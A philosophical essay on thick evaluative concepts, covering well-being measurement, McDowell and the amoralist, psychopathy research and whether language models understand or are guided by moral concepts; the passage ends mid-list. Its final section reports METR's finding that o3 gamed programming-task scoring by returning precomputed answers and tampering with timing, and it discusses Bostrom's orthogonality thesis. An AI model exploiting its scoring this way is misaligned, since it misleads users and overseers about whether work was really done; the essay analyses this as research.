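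Alexandrova leaves open whether values are facts. Non-cognitivists can make mixed claims, and so can people who think "well-being" has separable descriptive and evaluative parts. But mixed claims support the view that people need values to establish some facts, since nobody can find out what raises well-being without a standard for what counts as well-being.

### Three measures of well-being

Psychologists mostly work with three conceptions of well-being. The first is happiness, or a balance of positive over negative emotions, which researchers measure by asking people at various moments how they feel. The second is satisfaction with one's life as a whole, which people report by answering one or a few questions. The third is flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning.

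The choice of well-being measure can affect the results. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Later research, some of it by Kahneman, found that happiness keeps rising with income for most people, which makes this example less striking, but the measures can still disagree.

Suppose a council can pay for either a training scheme or a park. The scheme would raise average life satisfaction by 0.6 points and average happiness by 0.1, while the park would raise them by 0.2 and 0.4. If the council's index gives life satisfaction a weight of *w* and happiness a weight of 1 − *w*, the gains in well-being are:

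- Training scheme: 0.6*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.5*w*
- Park: 0.2*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 − 0.2*w*

The scheme does more for well-being only if *w* is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. Two economists could agree on all four measurements and still disagree about which project raises well-being more.

A definition also rules out some findings in advance. As Alexandrova points out, researchers who measure well-being by life satisfaction can't find that a constant complainer's life is going well. Those who measure only emotions can't find that a tormented artist's life is going well, however much she endorses it. But the definition doesn't determine whether commuting makes people less satisfied. Researchers can still get an unwelcome answer after choosing a measure, which distinguishes a mixed claim from wishful thinking.

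### Nagel's distinction and the example of anaemia

The strongest reply to Alexandrova comes from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel accepted that scientists use evaluative terms, but distinguished judging how far something meets a standard from endorsing the standard. Alexandrova and Fabian's *Democratising Measurement* (2022) illustrates this with his example of anaemia. A vet who calls a dog anaemic may only be reporting that its blood meets an agreed definition. Nagel called this a characterising judgment. She may also be saying that the dog's condition is bad, which he called an appraising judgment. Someone who didn't care about dogs could make the characterising judgment just as accurately.

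We can apply this to well-being by turning mixed claims into conditionals. The psychologist June Gruber and her colleagues found that positive emotions can harm people's problem-solving and relationships. They could say that happiness can reduce well-being *if* well-being is good functioning over a whole life, instead of making the claim without that condition. Even someone who thinks well-being simply is happiness could accept the conditional.

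Alexandrova objects that researchers still have to choose which conditionals to investigate. They can't adopt the community's conception of well-being, because people within a community disagree. They can't study every conception either, because there are too many, including some that identify well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state. And if they leave the choice to philosophers or politicians, she thinks, they waste what they have learnt. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to think that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happens to orphans in institutions. She cites Elizabeth Anderson's point that observations never entail a scientific theory but can be evidence for it, and that facts can support value judgments in the same way. Foot had hoped to find this weaker relation between facts and evaluations in morals.

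In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) defends Nagel. He suggests that researchers could report how many people hold each conception, or pick one because nobody has studied it yet. He also argues that philosophers or politicians who ignored what psychologists know about orphans would be doing their own job badly. Peters adds that conditionals prevent some of the confusion that worries Alexandrova, because they keep the definition explicit.

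Peters seems right that researchers can put their findings in this form without losing any evidence. Doing so is harder in practice, because value judgments keep coming up during the research. Researchers studying divorce must decide whether to interview couples a few months or many years afterwards, and this depends partly on whether they see divorce only as a loss or also as a chance to grow. They can add each such decision to the "if" clause, provided they notice it. The council, however, wants to know which project would make people better off, and it can learn that from a conditional only if it accepts the "if" clause. Nagel's distinction therefore shows that scientists can use an evaluative standard without endorsing it, but not that they can do this research without one.

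### Who decides what well-being is

Alexandrova thinks that mixed claims can be objective if scientists avoid two mistakes. They may impose a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they are relying on a conception at all. She was told of a UK Treasury economist who declared, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" To guard against both mistakes, she proposes three rules:

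1. Find the value judgments behind a measure and state them openly.
2. Check whether the finding holds on all the conceptions of well-being in dispute. If it does, nobody has to choose between them.
3. If it doesn't, let the people concerned discuss the choice, including researchers, officials and those whose well-being is in question.

Her example is a consultation that the UK's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office published its proposed measures and asked the public whether they were complete and properly balanced. The final set included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, but also life expectancy and education.

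Alexandrova and Fabian go further and propose that the people studied should help to design the measure. They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, when developing a concept of thriving. People who have lived in poverty know things about their own well-being that researchers don't. Researchers know how to construct and test a scale, and service providers know what will work in practice. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that scientists may define "well-being" as they like in highly theoretical work, but they are more worried about research that affects policy. For instance, if economists find that treating mental illness is the cheapest way to raise life satisfaction, a government might make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit. Thoma (2023), in *Social Science Policy and Democracy*, likewise warns that such measures can let a few people's values influence policy without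 the usual democratic process.

This is a good reason to consult people, but doing so makes a measure objective only in the sense that the public has examined the measure's values and had a chance to reject them. Consultation doesn't show that the values are right. A village might agree after long discussion that a woman's life goes well if she obeys her husband, and Putnam would want to say the village was mistaken.

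The council's calculation assumes that a rise in satisfaction from 3 to 4 is as large as one from 7 to 8. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that nobody has shown this for measures of well-being. Physicists sometimes took centuries to develop scales with equal steps, and he doubts that scientists could repeat this work for each community's preferred definition of well-being.

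### Replacing the term with a neutral one

Ohnesorge's main example is the measurement of earthquakes. Early scales ranked earthquakes by intensity, which they judged by effects that people cared about. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, and its criteria ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". In 1935 Charles Richter introduced magnitude, which he calculated from the size of the waves on a seismograph. Its successor is based on an earthquake's moment, which is the area of the fault that slipped, multiplied by the distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. These scales are far more precise, and seismologists have used the moment scale to learn about the earth's interior. But they give each earthquake a single number, while its intensity varies from street to street. They were therefore of little use for mapping where people were in danger, and seismologists later revived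 intensity scales based on residents' reports.

Whether a neutral term can replace a thick one depends on what the research is for. A doctor loses almost nothing by writing "haemoglobin below 120 grams per litre" instead of "anaemia" in a woman's notes. Someone had to choose that threshold, but hardly anyone disputes that a serious lack of haemoglobin is bad for people. Similarly, "life satisfaction" can replace "well-being" in a study of how commuters answer a questionnaire, but not in advice to a government that wants to know whether its citizens are better off, unless the government already accepts that being satisfied is what matters.

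Another case is "rape", whose normative content in scientific work John Dupré discussed in 2007. Biologists have used the word for mallards and scorpionflies, whose males sometimes force females to mate, and some have also offered evolutionary explanations of rape in human beings. For mallards, "forced copulation" is a better term, because nobody is asking whether the male wronged the female. In human beings, however, rape doesn't require force. A man who has sex with an unconscious woman rapes her, and a man who uses threats to get sex may also be committing rape. To classify such cases, we have to ask whether the woman was free to refuse, which involves judging which kinds of pressure are unacceptable. Researchers could still study forced copulation in human beings, but they would be explaining only some rapes. If they then gave advice on preventing rape, they would have to show that their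 explanation also covers the others.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that "intelligence" is a thick concept too, since calling people intelligent praises them as well as describing what they can do. Intelligence tests consist of up to 15 tasks, such as explaining words and repeating a series of digits. People disagree about which abilities count, so some psychologists propose studying *g* instead. This statistical factor accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one task to do well on the others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* may vary with the choice of tasks and does not capture more specific abilities. They add that psychologists defend the tests by showing that scores predict health, education and success at work, outcomes that matter because people value them.

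This last point doesn't make *g* evaluative. People also value bridges, but "tensile strength" is a descriptive term. Psychologists who want to know why test scores are correlated can talk about *g* and drop the word "intelligence". But Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first intelligence test in 1905 to identify pupils who needed help, and British schools later used such tests to decide who would get a more academic education. For these purposes, someone has to judge which abilities a school should look for, and they can't derive that judgment from a statistical factor.

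Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find the same problem in machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. SuperGLUE, released in 2019, averaged the scores on eight language tasks to measure progress towards "general-purpose language understanding". A researcher can report a SuperGLUE score without evaluating anything beyond success at those tasks. But if she concludes that one system understands language better than another, she assumes that the eight tasks are the ones that matter and that they matter equally. HELM, a later benchmark, included a task on detecting toxic language. Its designers chose tasks for their social importance and said openly that the choice involved values.

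### Language models and concepts that seem only to describe

Readers can question such an assumption only if they know about it. The philosopher Rowan Bell uses the term "descriptive masquerade" for thick concepts that people take to be purely descriptive. Bell's example is obesity (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*). Doctors treat "obese" as a neutral word, although it carries judgments about people's self-discipline and worth. A study of diabetes could replace the word with "a body mass index of 30 or more" and lose nothing.

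Gur-Arieh and colleagues extend Bell's idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a manager gives a model a stack of CVs and asks which candidate is the most qualified. "Qualified" might mean productive, good at leading others or easy to work with. If the model just names a candidate, the manager may think she has learnt a fact about the applicants, when the answer depends on a standard she never saw and might have rejected. The paper calls this *ambiguity collapse*. It argues from examples and doesn't measure how often this happens or how much harm it does.

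Human recruiters also choose between candidates without explaining what they mean by "qualified". Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models make the problem worse because so many people consult the same few systems, often treat the answer as final, and have no way to appeal it. They suggest that a model could offer several interpretations side by side. In one system they describe, a model judges each post on a website against several wordings of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, a person reviews the policy.

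Nagel's conditionals would help here as well. A model's answer could be that the third candidate is best if "qualified" means having the most experience managing a team, and that the fifth is best if it means technical skill. The manager could check both statements against the CVs but would still have to decide what she wanted from the person she hired.

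## Understanding a thick concept without being moved by it

A vet can tell which dogs are anaemic without caring about dogs. It is less clear that someone who doesn't care about suffering can understand "cruel" as well as the rest of us. If he can't, anyone who fully understands the concept must be inclined to treat an act's cruelty as a reason not to do it.

### Four things that usually go together

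Suppose a manager imitates an employee's stammer in meetings, and a colleague called Ruth is watching. Ruth may have any of the following:

- *Correct application.* She can tell that imitating the stammer is cruel and that the manager's blunt remarks about sales are not, and she can go on to judge new cases.
- *Knowledge of the point.* She knows why people have the concept. They mind when others suffer, and want to discourage those who enjoy or ignore it.
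- *Acceptance.* She shares this concern, so she thinks the cruelty of the imitation counts against it.
- *Motivation.* She is inclined to put a stop to it, or at least not to laugh.

Evaluative commitment is stable acceptance and motivation. The question about outsiders in section 4 was whether anyone can apply a thick concept without knowing its point. People fairly often seem to have some of the other parts without the rest. The woman in section 9 who left her religious community can still apply "chaste" but no longer accepts its point. If she still feels uneasy in a short skirt, her motivation has outlasted her acceptance. A severely depressed man may accept that it would be callous to ignore a friend's letter but have no inclination to answer it.

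"Point" can mean several things. In *The points of concepts*, Queloz distinguishes practical, evaluative, animating and inferential points. A historian might claim that the concept of chastity helped keep inheritance certain, but villagers could use the concept without knowing this. They do need to know what people who praise chastity care about, and Ruth needs the same sort of knowledge about cruelty.

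### What a kind person sees

McDowell thought that a person's view of a situation can be enough to move her. He defended this in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), a reply to Foot's 1972 view that moral reasons depend on a person's interests or desires. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) gives the example of a man whose words have embarrassed someone. If he sees the embarrassment as a reason to apologise, we can say that he wants to apologise. But on McDowell's account he has this desire because of what he sees. The desire isn't something separate that turns a neutral fact into a reason.

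In "Virtue and Reason", McDowell argues that a kind person acts as she does because the situation requires it. If she also needed some incentive, such as a good reputation, her act wouldn't show kindness. So her sensitivity to what situations require fully explains her kind acts. But if a man could see a situation exactly as she does and do nothing, her sensitivity wouldn't fully explain her act, because he would have it too. McDowell therefore denies that this could happen. Following Aristotle, he says that if the man does nothing, a desire to do something else has clouded his view of the situation.

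One of McDowell's examples is a person who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. On his view, if she is kind, the party gives her no reason to leave while her friend needs her. In his terms, her friend's need *silences* the reason she would otherwise have to go, rather than outweighing it. Someone who stays but has to fight the urge to go is only self-controlled, which Aristotle distinguished from being virtuous.

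Critics have called silencing psychologically unrealistic. In *Virtuous Construal: In Defense of Silencing*, Vigani replies that it has a narrower scope than people usually assume and does not require virtuous people to be detached or unfeeling. A kind person could presumably be sorry to miss the party without regarding it as a reason to go.

McDowell's argument is about virtuous people, so it doesn't imply that everyone who grasps the concept of kindness is committed to being kind. He says that a kind person needn't even have the concept, as long as she thinks of what she does as "the thing to do". In *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements*, Noordhof (1999) explains that, on McDowell's view, people who lack virtue may also have some idea of cruelty, though they don't see it as it really is. They aren't irrational, because what they lack is more like a perceptual capacity.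 McDowell can therefore agree with Foot that a villain may be perfectly consistent, and deny only that the villain sees everything a virtuous person sees.

To show that understanding brings commitment, we would have to add that nobody fully grasps "kind" without seeing situations as a kind person does. Hardly anyone would then fully grasp the concept. The friend who stayed but longed for the party wouldn't, and since McDowell thinks the virtues can't be separated (see section 4), neither would a gentle and attentive man who was a coward. Yet people like these teach their children the word "kind", and seem to teach it well.

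### Patrick, who can't be bothered

David Brink and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir think that a person could make a moral judgment, mean it, and not care. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. In Svavarsdóttir's 1999 example, Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger persecuted for political reasons. She meets Patrick, who could help another such stranger while sacrificing almost nothing. Patrick agrees that he has a moral obligation to help and that the injustice is enormous, but he can't be bothered, and he shows no regret afterwards. We can add that he calls his own refusal callous.

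Hare's explanation for such cases was that people sometimes use moral words in inverted commas, to mean only what others would call right or wrong. If Patrick talks this way, he is reporting other people's standards and isn't making a moral judgment of his own. This seems right about some speakers. For example, an atheist who says that it would be sinful to work on a Sunday is probably telling us what believers think.

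Brink objected that an amoralist needn't be talking about conventional standards. Suppose Patrick thinks boiling lobsters alive is cruel, although everyone he knows disagrees, and he goes on eating them. He can't mean that other people call it cruel. Hare might say Patrick means that they *would* call it cruel if they thought harder about lobsters. But Patrick would then have to work out for himself what the concept applies to, which is more than repeating what he has heard.

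Michael Smith makes a comparison with a woman, blind from birth, who has a machine that lets her feel the colours of things through her skin. She uses "red" reliably, but many people would deny that she has mastered the concept. Similarly, Patrick's reliable use of "callous" doesn't prove that he fully understands it. The comparison works less well for someone who used to care. A woman who loses her sight at forty still knows what red is, so a nurse who stops caring about her patients may still know what callousness is.

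Smith also allows for cases like the depressed man. According to Noordhof, Smith holds only that a person who judges an act right will be motivated to do it *if she is practically rational*, and depression can interfere with that rationality. But Patrick isn't depressed and seems to reason well, so Smith has to say either that Patrick is irrational or that he doesn't really judge that he ought to help.

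Philosophers who accept that amoralists are possible say that the kind person knows what Patrick knows and also cares about strangers. As Noordhof explains, they can add that people normally have such concerns because of their biology or upbringing. We therefore expect anyone who calls an act cruel to oppose it, even if the meaning of "cruel" doesn't guarantee this.

McDowell answers that nobody can say what the additional concern is. The kind person's concern for her friends explains why she wants to comfort this friend, but not why she acts on that concern today rather than on her others. To explain that, we need her whole conception of how to live. She couldn't write it down as rules, and we can understand it only by following how she sees particular situations. If McDowell is right, we can't explain her action by first describing what she knows in terms that anyone would accept and then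 adding a desire that we understand separately.

But even this doesn't show that whoever understands her must be moved. McDowell says that to make sense of her actions we have to share, "or at least comprehend", her perception of what matters. Someone who comprehends it without sharing it, as Williams's observer does, may fully understand why she stayed with her friend, even though he would have gone to the party himself.

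### Engaged and disengaged grasp

In 2006 A. W. Moore distinguished two ways to grasp a thick concept. People who grasp it in the *disengaged* way can recognise when it applies and understand others who use it. To grasp it in the *engaged* way, they must also feel enough at home with it to use it themselves, both in how they think about the world and in how they live. For example, someone who isn't Jewish can know what counts as breaking the Sabbath, but only a person who recognises an obligation to keep it has an engaged grasp of the concept.

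This distinction explains why both sides find their own view obvious, since engaged grasp brings commitment by definition and disengaged grasp doesn't require it. But Patrick doesn't fit easily into either group. He uses "callous" in his own thinking, even about himself, but it makes no difference to how he lives. Moore's engaged grasp combines acceptance with motivation, and Patrick's case depends on separating them.

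If McDowell's followers say that a "full" view of cruelty includes being moved by it, then Patrick lacks one by definition. To make a claim that could turn out false, they need to identify some other difference between people who care about cruelty and people who don't. For example, two experienced nurses, one of whom has stopped caring, might see a visitor keep correcting an old man's grammar in front of his grandchildren. We could test whether the nurse who has stopped caring notices without prompting that this is cruel, and whether she can explain why it is worse than correcting him in private. If she does much worse than her colleague, there is something she fails to see. If she does just as well, calling her view "clouded" seems to add nothing to saying that she no longer cares.

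If an amoralist applied a thick concept less accurately than people who care about it, those who think he can understand it could reply that people who care simply pay more attention. They would still have to show that he isn't just repeating what he has heard. His verdicts on new cases would help, especially if he disagreed with his neighbours and gave good reasons.

A skilful bully is a harder case for McDowell, because the bully may notice more than a kind person does. He can tell from a brief hesitation that an employee is ashamed of his stammer, and he knows which joke about it will hurt most. McDowell could answer that the bully sees the man's shame as an opportunity, while a kind person sees it as a reason to be gentle. This is true, but it shows that the bully doesn't accept the concern behind the concept of cruelty, not that he fails to understand the concept.

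### Evidence from psychopathy

Philosophers often treat psychopaths as real-life amoralists. Psychopaths typically show little empathy or remorse, and many manipulate or harm others. Whether they understand what is wrong with this also matters in law, because some theories of criminal responsibility require offenders to be able to grasp moral considerations.

Much of the debate concerns a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to develop in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, an experimenter describes a transgression, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong elsewhere. Most children can tell the two kinds of transgression apart by age four. They say that hitting would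 be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas would then be fine.

*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes how James Blair used this test in 1995 with psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having psychopathic disorder. He compared ten patients who scored high on a psychopathy checklist with ten who did not. The high scorers failed to separate moral from conventional transgressions. Neil Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and Blame*, points out that they treated too many acts as moral wrongs, not too few. They tended to deny that *any* transgression would be acceptable, whoever permitted it.

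Some psychologists attribute this to a lack of empathy. If the patients didn't feel for the victims, they might not have seen suffering as a reason that holds whatever the rules are. But perhaps the patients wanted to seem reformed and thought it safest to condemn everything, in which case they could have known the difference and concealed it.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, redesigned the test so that offenders could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the listed acts would be wrong even without any rule against them, and asked which ones. This time the total psychopathy score didn't predict how well people did, though some of its components did, as did IQ. They concluded only that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what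 is morally wrong. This seems right, though the test may measure what people know about other people's standards, and someone who uses "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense could pass it.

Larger bodies of evidence support the same conclusion. In 2018 Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with people's decisions in moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with their moral reasoning, so it accounted for only about 2.6% and 1% of the variation. Larsen thinks this challenges the popular belief that psychopaths can't make moral judgments. He cites two reviews with similar conclusions, one from 2013 and one from 2020 that he co-wrote. The few people with the most extreme scores could still have a serious problem, even though the correlations are small. According to *Narrative approaches to the morality of persons with antisocial personalities*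 (2025), many researchers now agree that laboratory studies haven't settled whether psychopaths lack moral understanding to a degree that reduces their responsibility.

Some experiments try to separate judgment from motivation. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students read dilemmas and answered "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" Those with more psychopathic traits, particularly emotional ones, more often said they would do the harmful but useful thing. The traits did not predict whether students called it acceptable. We would expect this if people can agree in their judgments but differ in what moves them. However, the choices were imaginary, and the participants were students, not diagnosed psychopaths.

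Other researchers have studied which values psychopathic people accept. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 men how strongly they supported five kinds of value, including fairness and the prevention of harm. Nine studies using measures of this kind, with 4,294 participants in total, provide preliminary evidence that psychopathic people have somewhat different values from others. They may also differ in how they understand society's standards. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. Both personal standards and understanding of society's standards seemed to contribute to the link between psychopathy and people's answers.

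People with psychopathic traits may also reach ordinary verdicts in an unusual way. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* mentions brain-imaging studies in which they seemed to rely more on abstract reasoning and stored knowledge, and less on emotional processes, than other people. They might then resemble Smith's blind woman, who identifies colours correctly by touch. But we can't determine from brain scans whether she has the concept of red or they have the concept of cruelty.

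In all these studies, people said what was wrong or acceptable, what they would do, or which values they supported, but they didn't have to tell cruel acts from rude ones. A patient in Blair's study might have insisted that talking in class is as wrong as hitting, even if the teacher allows it, yet called only the hitting cruel. Conversely, an offender could pass Aharoni's test by remembering which acts people condemn, yet be unable to say whether a new joke was cruel or merely tactless.

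A better experiment would measure all four parts separately, as we would also want to do with a language model (see section 13). Researchers could ask people with high and low psychopathy scores whether unfamiliar acts were cruel, why anyone would mind, and whether the cruelty counted against the act. They could then give everyone a real chance to prevent something cruel by making a small sacrifice. Even one person who answered the first two questions as well as anybody but was indifferent to cruelty would be strong evidence that understanding doesn't require commitment. If no such person turned up, the reason might still be a practical one about how people learn the concept. Children who don't mind cruelty may rarely learn to recognise it well, just as children who are bored by music rarely learn to hear when a singer is slightly flat.

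## Language models: using thick concepts and being guided by them

If fully understanding "cruel" required being disposed to avoid cruelty, then a machine that mastered the word would have that disposition. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on this. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. One of his examples is an intelligent system whose only final goal is to calculate further decimal places of pi. Language models now use words like "cruel" fluently, so researchers can compare what these systems seem to understand with what they do.

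### What it would take to refute the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He expects some philosophers to object that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He replies that, even if there are, an agent might be excellent at finding means to its ends and still lack the ability to understand such facts fully.

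Someone who wants to use thick concepts against the thesis therefore has to establish three things:

1. Anyone who fully grasps "cruel" treats the cruelty of an act as a reason against it.
2. No agent can be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense without fully grasping concepts like this one.
3. The resulting commitment is strong enough to rule out most final goals.

Amoralists such as Patrick (see section 12) already make the first claim doubtful, and the second looks no easier to defend. A system that wanted electricity to calculate pi might have to predict how people would react if it cut off a hospital's power, and knowing that they would call this cruel, and why, would help. But Williams's observer can know that much without sharing their outlook. The difficulty with the third claim is that one reason can outweigh another. The system might count the cruelty as a reason against its plan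 and still go ahead because calculating pi mattered more to it.

Bostrom's thesis is also only about what is possible, so it could be true even if machines that learn from human writing usually turn out kind.

### What training teaches a model about "cruel"

A language model first learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the word that came next more probable. The usual penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. Suppose a story describes a manager imitating an employee's stammer and continues, "It was a cruel thing to do." A model that gave "cruel" a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.7.

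To learn to predict the text of novels, court reports and family quarrels on the internet, a model has to pick up which acts people call cruel. It also has to pick up the reasons people give when asked why, because the text includes those too. In this respect it is better placed to learn the concept than McDowell's outsider, who makes no attempt to understand why people care.

However, the penalty for prediction errors does not favour kindness. Errors on a sadist's diary count as much as errors on a nurse's, and a model that predicts well can continue either. Some representation of the outlook behind "cruel" therefore helps a model predict text, but adopting that outlook does not.

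Companies then train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that follow a written list of principles, and by rewarding success at tasks that a program can score, such as coding problems. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes the model before this stage as a mixture of billions of possible personas, one of which the later training makes prominent.

It is hard to tell what each stage of training contributes. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight models to describe their own ethics and resolve five well-known dilemmas. They suggest that the models' caution and politeness came from the later training, and their familiarity with moral philosophy from predicting text. They add that this is only an inference, because nobody outside the AI companies can separate the two stages experimentally.

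### From Delphi to tests with buried details

Delphi was an early attempt to teach a language model moral judgment directly. Liwei Jiang and colleagues described it in a preprint in 2021 and in a journal article in 2025. They took a model already trained to predict text and trained it further on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. Delphi learnt, for instance, that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. People agreed with more than nine in ten of its verdicts on cases it hadn't seen.

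In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues think that Delphi modelled common intuitions without any deeper competence. They compare it to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematics questions, including mistakes such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller. Predicting those answers wouldn't make the system good at mathematics. They also cite Albrecht and colleagues (2022), who reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

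The comparison with mathematics works less well for thick concepts, because a whole community can be wrong about division, but it is less clear that everyone could be wrong about what counts as rude. A model that perfectly predicted what people would call rude, in every new case, would apply the concept correctly in the sense used in section 12, but whether it had anything more than correct application would remain open.

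Few tests have tried to find out. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared these with a supposedly correct answer. Only 23 examined whether models could weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict. Almost all the papers presented cases in which somebody had already picked out what mattered, which *Beyond Verdicts* compares to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

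Kilov and colleagues designed two experiments to measure the difference this makes. In the first, six models and some members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. They had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without judging the case themselves. In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new cases, removed morally loaded language from them and hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones.

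The researchers expressed the results as log-odds, β, relative to the answers from the public. We can convert these into the chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer, which is 1/(1 + e^−β). For identifying the relevant features, this gives:

| Model | Published cases | New cases with buried features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
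| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four of the six models beat the public on published cases, and three did worse than the public on the new ones. The differences are modest, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers chose the best one for each case. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than anyone else. Either philosophical training doesn't help people see what matters in everyday situations, or it does, but the assessors, who were also members of the public, didn't notice.

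The experiments weren't about thick concepts, but the second is relevant to them because it removed loaded language. If a case describes a manager as having *humiliated* an employee, a model can infer from that word alone that he was cruel. If the case describes only how he repeated her sentences slowly while others laughed, the model has to work out for itself that "cruel" applies. McDowell's argument concerns this latter kind of task, and some models were worse at it than people were.

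Newer models seem less easily distracted. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 1,000 cases, presenting each case first alone and then with additions such as an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat. The models listed the relevant features each time, and a separate program scored how similar in meaning the two lists were. The average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The additions often changed how many features a model listed but apparently not what the features were. A much smaller model did badly, which suggests the method can detect failure.

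The 2026 experiment doesn't overturn the earlier result. It had no human participants for comparison, and the researchers kept only cases with a high proportion of morally charged words, so the models may have had the clues that the 2025 experiment removed. The researchers also point out that a model that gave the same bland list for every version of a case would look perfectly stable. They say their results concern reasoning about cases in text and don't show how a model would behave.

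### Imitating moral reasoning

In 2026 Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for better tests. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. Their main worry is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. They also note that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once and that standards differ between cultures.

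One of the co-authors, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026). They would use questions that models can't have seen before and vary one detail at a time. For example, a model's verdict on a husband's lie to his wife should depend on whether he is lying to surprise her with a party, but not on whether he lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be.

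Many models have failed simpler tests of this kind. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were relabelled "(A)" and "(B)". Lazar nevertheless thinks today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the average person. He may disagree with May less than he seems to, because he is mostly talking about recognising reasons, and he says someone can know the right thing to do without being disposed to do it.

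Other writers conflate understanding with commitment. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the facsimile problem as imitating moral reasoning without "stable underlying commitments", whereas Haas and colleagues describe it as imitation without genuine understanding. These descriptions are equivalent only if understanding requires commitment, which is the point in dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful, concluding that current models lack moral competence *if* the term is reserved for agents with motivation and concern for others.

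### Admitting to a cheat

We can ask whether a model has an evaluative commitment, for instance against dishonesty, without deciding whether it feels anything.

Models' statements about their values are weak evidence. Neuman and colleagues found that the eight models emphasised fairness and preventing harm, and usually defended a choice once they had made it. The researchers also caution that such statements may be role-play or rationalisation. In 2024 research reviewed in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, Nunes and colleagues compared the abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old models, endorsed with their judgments about particular cases. The values accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in the judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people, who aren't very consistent either.

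A model's conduct is better evidence of whether thick concepts guide it. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that several models got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. For example, when OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster, it returned an answer that the scoring software had already worked out and interfered with the timing. It exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of other tasks. METR thought this was partly because the model could see exactly how the first set was scored. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such conduct was what the user had wanted, it said no in all ten trials.

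"Cheating" is a thick term, and it seems to fit what o3 did. METR doesn't discuss thick concepts, but we could take o3 to be a mechanical Patrick, who recognises that an act is a cheat and does it anyway. There are three reasons to hesitate:

- o3 gave its verdict after the event, in answer to a question. Perhaps nothing in the model represented the act as a cheat while it was writing the code.
- It may have been reporting what *users* would object to, in Hare's inverted-commas sense.
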